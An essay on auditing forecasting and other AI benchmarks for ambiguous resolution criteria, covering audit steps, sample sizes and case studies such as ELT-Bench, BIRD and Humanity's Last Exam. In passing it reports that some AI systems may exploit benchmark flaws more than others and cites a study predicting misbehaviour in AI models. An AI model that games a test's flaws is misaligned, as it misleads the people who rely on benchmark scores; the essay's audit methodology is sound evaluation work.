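The 12 flawed questions make up 8.1% of the sample, even though an AI agent had given each of them the top mark for clarity. In the separate sample of 100 that an expert resolved by hand, only three had to be annulled. The samples are small, but both figures can be right, because an ambiguous question still resolves cleanly if the ambiguous case never arises. For example, one of the 1,499 questions asked whether Russia or China would "explicitly declare" that it would not implement renewed UN sanctions on Iran. This would be hard to resolve if one of them only hinted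 at refusing, but easy if neither said anything.

The pipeline also affects which subjects the benchmark covers. Under its instructions, a reasonable forecast for each question should lie between 5% and 95%, ideally between 30% and 70%, and the agent can change a question's threshold to bring the forecast into that range. The base rate for a coup is about 3% per country per year, so most coup questions would be excluded. This is sensible for a benchmark that has to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones with few questions, but the benchmark would be of little use to people who worry about rare disasters.

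### Does a long criterion test reading?

The Niger draft is about 300 words long, though the question itself fits on one line. A sceptic could object that scoring well on such questions mostly shows that a model can interpret detailed rules.

Prediction markets have a similar problem. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a contract about Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a US rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter didn't meet the criteria, but the ruling went against them. A standard test of trading skill would classify these traders as unskilled, although they knew what had happened and misjudged only how the rule would be applied. The paper adds that its own measure can't separate predicting an event from predicting how somebody will interpret a criterion, and questions whether the separation is meaningful.

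Shorter criteria would not have helped those traders, because forecasters would then have to guess what the resolver means. With explicit criteria they have to read carefully instead, which is at least a skill that users want. Bosse and colleagues tell their forecasting models to study the exact wording and source, and give the example of two reputable sources that report Ukraine's debt as 1.84 billion and 7 billion hryvnia because they define it differently.

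The objection is stronger when a benchmark compares AI systems with people. A language model can read 300 words of criteria in moments and reread them for every question, while a person working through 200 questions will probably skim. Part of a model's lead could then come from reading the criteria more thoroughly.

Long criteria also do harm when their details pull them away from the headline. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaints that it is not uncommon for Metaculus questions to resolve against the plain answer because of what most people would call a technicality, and that demanding Metaculus' level of precision would discourage many people from writing questions. Metaculus tells its moderators to remove a complicating detail if it doesn't make the question more insightful, and to check that the headline covers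 neither more nor less than the criteria. By that standard, the criteria for a question titled "Will there be a coup in Niger?" should not exclude failed attempts.

Question writers can leave some details to be decided when they are needed. *Systematizing Epistemics* contrasts writing every detail in advance with stating general principles and a procedure for deciding the details as they arise. The Niger draft does some of both, since clause 2 lists cases and clause 7 sets up a panel. It lacks a statement of purpose, such as "This question is about whether people inside the state try to take power from the ruler", which would guide the panel in unforeseen cases. The statement would have to go in the criteria, because Metaculus, for one, normally ignores a question's background section when resolving it.

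Shared definitions would further reduce how much forecasters have to read. *Guidelines*, written for a dictionary of resolution terms, gives definitions version numbers, as programmers do for software, so that a forecast can be scored by the wording in force when it was made. A benchmark could define "coup attempt, version 1.0" once and use it for 190 countries, and human forecasters would have to study it only once. Metaculus warns against linking one question to another instead of repeating the terms, because people who have to reread the terms sometimes find ambiguities in them. For AI forecasters, a benchmark can both share a definition and repeat it in full by pasting the same versioned text into every prompt.

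## How can a benchmark be audited for definitional problems?

Careful criteria reduce disputes without ending them. To find out how many contested questions a benchmark contains, and whether they affect its ranking, auditors can rule again on questions that have closed and compare their answers with the official ones. A full audit has six steps:

1. Write down the alternative definitions to test and the rule for drawing a sample, before looking at any results.
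2. Draw the sample.
3. Have two people resolve each question separately. They see the criteria and the permitted sources but not the official ruling or the models' forecasts. Each answers "yes", "no" or "the criteria don't settle it", and notes the evidence.
4. Measure how often the two agree with each other and with the official ruling.
5. Sort the contested cases by cause. Correct clerical errors, and annul or postpone questions with missing facts.
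6. Resolve the remaining cases again under each alternative definition. Score every model each time, and report the range of scores and whether the ranking holds.

When events are rare, two people can agree on almost every question and still disagree about many of the events, so step 4 should include the overlap between their "yes" answers as well as their raw agreement. Kappa doesn't always help, because chance-corrected measures are unstable when nearly all the answers are the same. For this reason, *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading text affects language models, reports raw agreement for its own audit.

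The alternatives in step 6 should be readings that the published criteria leave open. If a question plainly excluded failed attempts, re-scoring its forecasts as though they counted would lower the scores of models that interpreted it correctly. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tests whether a system can predict misbehaviour in AI models from their training data, does something close to step 6. It counts a case as a yes if the measured effect reaches a threshold. The main result held when it raised that threshold or dropped the smallest effects. But these changes could not turn a no into a yes, so the test covers only stricter definitions.

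An auditor can quickly check whether definitions could change a ranking with a worst-case test, which rules every contested question in the way that most helps the second-placed model. If the leader stays ahead, no choice of definition can change their order. In the tests by Bosse and colleagues, for example, it would take about 23 changed rulings to close the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, even if the two forecasts differed by 0.2 each time and every change favoured GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 would therefore keep its lead under any definition if an audit found only ten contested questions with differences of that size. With 30, the order could change, so the auditor would have to work through the definitions one at a time.

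A change in ranking also means little if the models were practically tied. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) examined a leaderboard for models that predict series of numbers. The data could distinguish fewer than two steps among the top ten places, and the leading group had 3 or 17 members depending on the rule for forming it. An audit should therefore report both whether the order changes and whether the gaps between models are larger than chance would produce.

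### How many questions to check

The expert who checked 100 random questions for Bosse and colleagues wanted to annul three. To estimate the share of faulty questions in the full set, Bosse and colleagues treated every possible share as equally likely and then updated on the expert's result. This gives a 95% range of 1.1% to 8.4%, or about 16 to 126 of the 1,499 questions. A sample four times as large with the same share of faults would narrow the range to about 1.7% to 5.2%, but checking it would take one person 87 hours at the expert's average of 13 minutes per question.

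Random samples work worse for contested definitions, because a handful of cases can decide the ranking. Suppose that 4 of 200 questions are contested and the auditor draws 50 at random. The chance that the sample misses all four is

(150/200) × (149/199) × (148/198) × (147/197) = 0.31.

A sample of 100 would still miss all four 6% of the time. Finding one isn't enough, since the ranking may depend on the others. To have a 95% chance of catching all four, the auditor would need to check 198 of the 200 questions.

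An audit of rare events should therefore check every "yes" and every near miss. A near miss is a question that resolved "no" although something happened that another definition might count, such as a foiled plot or a mutiny. For coups, the quickest way to find near misses is to look up each country in several datasets, including the lists of plots and auto-coups. The invented benchmark has six clear coups and four contested cases, so the audit would cover ten questions. If two people each spent 13 minutes on every question, the audit would take a little over four hours of combined work, compared with 87 hours for all 200 questions.

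The auditor should also draw a random sample from the remaining 190 questions, in case the search missed something. The sample results need to be weighted to represent all 190. If one of 30 sampled questions were contested, the best estimate would be about six contested questions among the 190.

Auditors shouldn't choose questions because a particular model did badly on them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 programming problems, but OpenAI had picked those problems because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full set of 500, and the engineers didn't check the 362 problems outside the sample. Choosing questions this way would also bias a forecasting audit. If the auditor looks only at questions where one model's forecast was on the wrong side of 0.5, every changed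 ruling improves that model's score.

As a safeguard, *MisleadQA* used a published seed number to select a sample of 150 items before the annotators began, without regard to the models' answers. Both annotators passed 149 of the 150.

### What audits of other AI benchmarks found

The most detailed example of such an audit is from data engineering. ELT-Bench tests whether AI agents can build pipelines that collect data from scattered sources, load it into one database and reshape it into tables. A program compares each column of the agent's tables with an answer key. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) examined 660 columns that didn't match. An AI agent diagnosed each mismatch, and a data engineer reviewed every report. The paper attributed 442 mismatches to the agent under test and 218, or 33%, to the benchmark.

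| Fault in the benchmark | Columns | Example | What the auditors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking too rigid | 156 | A growth rate of 0.0441 failed because the key had 4.41, the same figure as a percentage | Changed the marking program |
| Ambiguous description | 32 | "The 2010 season" in football could mean 2009/10 or 2010/11 | Left it alone |
| Answer that nobody could derive | 30 | The "most influential" user turned out to be anyone with a reputation score of exactly 995, which ranked 306th | Removed the column |

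After these changes, the same agent passed 66 of 203 tables instead of 46. A second agent rose from 41 to 66, so the two tied.

Leaving the ambiguous descriptions unchanged is questionable. Zanoli and colleagues argue that agents should be able to handle unclear requests, but the answer key accepts only one football season, so an agent that makes the other defensible choice fails. To reward the handling of ambiguity, a benchmark would have to accept both readings or let the agent ask for clarification. Forecasting questions that use "coup" without defining it have the same fault.

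The audit also looked mainly for undeserved failures. Engineers checked 15 columns that had passed and confirmed that the agent's values matched the key, but this check couldn't reveal cases where the key and the agent were wrong in the same way. The corrected score may therefore be slightly too high.

The ELT-Bench audit also suggests why resolvers should work from scratch. Three annotators who read the finished diagnoses agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. For the 30 columns with underivable answers, three engineers wrote solutions without seeing the key or the AI's proposal, and pairs of them agreed only 57.8% of the time on average. Those columns were unusually hard, which explains part of the difference, but accepting a worked answer is also much easier than arriving at the same one independently.

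Correcting a benchmark can also reorder its leaderboard. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, studied tests in which an AI system turns a plain question into a database query. Two reviewers judged each suspect item separately, and four people discussed the disagreements. They found errors in 52.8% of the items they audited from one benchmark, BIRD. One question was about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its answer also counted kindergarten pupils. Jin and Zhu then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and re-ran 16 agents on them. Some agents moved by as many as nine places, and one rose from seventh to first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%.

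Before the corrections, the ranking on those 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set of 1,534. But the rankings on the 100 questions before and after the corrections had a correlation of only 0.32. A large question set with consistent errors can therefore produce a stable but wrong ranking.

### Has anyone audited a forecasting benchmark's answers?

The closest thing to a published audit is the check by Bosse and colleagues. It was careful and used a random sample, but it had only one resolver, so it can't show how often two people would read the criteria differently. The company that built the question set also paid for the check.

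*FinDeepForecast* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasts, reports similar checks on its own answers. For recurring figures, such as those in company accounts, its answers matched the original sources 99.8% of the time. For one-off events, where people had to judge what had happened, its annotators agreed 95% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant to coups. Disagreement between annotators isn't the same as error in the final answer, but a 5% error rate on one-off events would be large compared with the gaps between leading models.

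In an outside audit, Dominus recomputed ForecastBench's market scores from 423,396 resolved forecasts, using the benchmark's public code and data, but accepted the platforms' rulings on the outcomes. No outside group appears to have rechecked the outcomes of a forecasting benchmark's questions and published the results, so nobody knows what share of the questions on the main leaderboards is contested. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that the flaws they found in forecasting tests inflated reported performance, but argue that rankings could change because some systems may exploit the flaws more than others.

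The share matters because Brier scores vary far more between questions than between models. On the main panel of *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), the choice of question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the choice of model for 0.5%. The second figure is uncertain because the panel had only seven models, but a few unusual rulings can easily outweigh a difference that small.

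### WorldFork and auditable forecasts

*From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* (Wen and Gui, 2026) proposes WorldFork, a system that would make the forecasts themselves easier to audit. WorldFork starts from a public description of an event and writes several branching timelines of what might happen, giving each branch a probability. A ledger records the endings that the branches reach and any unresolved probability, and a fixed rule turns the ledger into a forecast.

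Such a record could solve a problem in step 6. Suppose the record for a country gave a 2% chance of a successful coup and a 6% chance of a failed one. An auditor could score the model on 0.02 under a narrow definition and 0.08 under a wide one, instead of using one probability for both. The record would also show whether a bad score came from misjudging the country or from misreading the question.

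The evidence that the method improves forecasts is weak. Wen and Gui tested it on 24 past events, which they masked to limit what the models could remember about the outcomes. Branching improved the average Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214. But the version without branches did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25.

Wen and Gui's companion paper in *WorldFork* reports that branching did better on 17 of the 24 events. If branching made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 6.4% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. The figure would have been 2.3% with 18 wins and 15% with 16. Changing the ruling on an event swaps which of two forecasts was closer, so one contested ruling could have made the result significant or moved it further from significance. The range for the average improvement also includes zero. Wen and Gui say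 that they explored several comparisons and that masking only partly prevents leakage, and they call the results pilot evidence.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) takes a similar approach but tests it on live questions, including some from Polymarket and Kalshi, so the outcomes can't leak into the model's training. Both systems record the forecaster's reasoning, not the benchmark's ruling. If the official answer is wrong, a forecast with a clear record will still get the wrong score. For coups, asking a separate question for each definition would provide the same probabilities with less work.

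### What a benchmark should publish

An outsider can only repeat the audit if the organisers keep and publish the right records.

| Record | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Full criteria, with the date of each clarification | Resolve the question again |
| Name and version of each source, with a saved copy | See the data that the resolver used |
| Evidence and reasoning for each ruling | Distinguish a misreading from a different definition |
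| Log of disputes, annulments and corrections | Trace a changed score to its cause |
| Share of contested questions, with a list | Judge whether a small lead means anything |
| Every model's forecasts | Re-score the models under another definition |

Some benchmarks already do part of this. Wang and colleagues record each outcome with evidence from the named source, and disclose that they wrote some questions when the outcomes were already visible. They drop questions whose outcomes they can't establish. This is reasonable for scoring, but a list of the dropped questions would show what kinds of event the benchmark leaves out.

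*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better model for contested items. It confirmed 641 of the 2,500 very difficult academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam, revised 1,170 and kept the other 689 in a separate "uncertain" set. Each uncertain question is labelled with the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who could resolve it. A forecasting benchmark could keep its contested coups in the same way, with the answer under each definition.

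The log should cover changes to the scoring as well as to the answers. Dominus found that on 4 March 2026 ForecastBench's leaderboard file switched from Brier scores, where lower is better, to the Brier Index, where higher is better, but kept the same column names. Anyone who plotted a model's progress across that date would have mixed two scales that run in opposite directions. Dominus could explain the switch because 239 earlier versions of the file are public.

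Corrections also need to reach people who reuse the questions, because later benchmarks can inherit old errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Publishing the sources lets developers train on them, as Good Judgment points out about ForecastBench. Organisers can withhold the evidence until a question closes, but they can't hide the criteria or the source without making forecasters guess what the question means.

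### The limits of an audit

The average of 13 minutes per question probably understates how long difficult questions take to audit. In the check by Bosse and colleagues, some questions took up to 55 minutes. If all ten questions in the invented coup audit took that long, two people would need about 18 hours in total. That is feasible for one audit, but not for every nightly update of a live benchmark.

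An audit's result also depends on the auditors' standards. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, found that published literature contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on LessWrong, the exam's makers then did their own check and found 18%, or 25% when they counted disagreement between experts differently. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, two groups reviewed the same 286 suspect tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 27.4% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken, while a panel of engineers put the figure at 34.1%.

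High agreement between reviewers can be misleading if they learned the same definition. Two political scientists who both learned to code coups from Powell and Thyne would agree that the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 was not a coup, and neither would mark the question as contested. It would be better to pair reviewers from different backgrounds, or to ask them to look for a reading of the question that would make the official answer wrong.

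Re-scoring can also be abused. In the invented benchmark, the developer of model W could try several definitions, find that the wide one puts W first, and publish only that table. *GroundedGEO* (2026), an audit of AI search rankings, warns against choosing a standard after seeing which one gives favourable results. It also argues that when two sets of labels conflict, reviewers should examine the annotators' reasons rather than simply choose the labels that produce the tidier ranking.

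The list of definitions in step 1 is the main protection. The organisers should publish it before the first forecasts arrive, say which definition is official, and report results for every definition on it. Existing codebooks are a good source because their compilers chose the rules without knowing how any AI model would score. If a contested event later reveals an unlisted definition, the auditors can still test it, provided they label it as a late addition.
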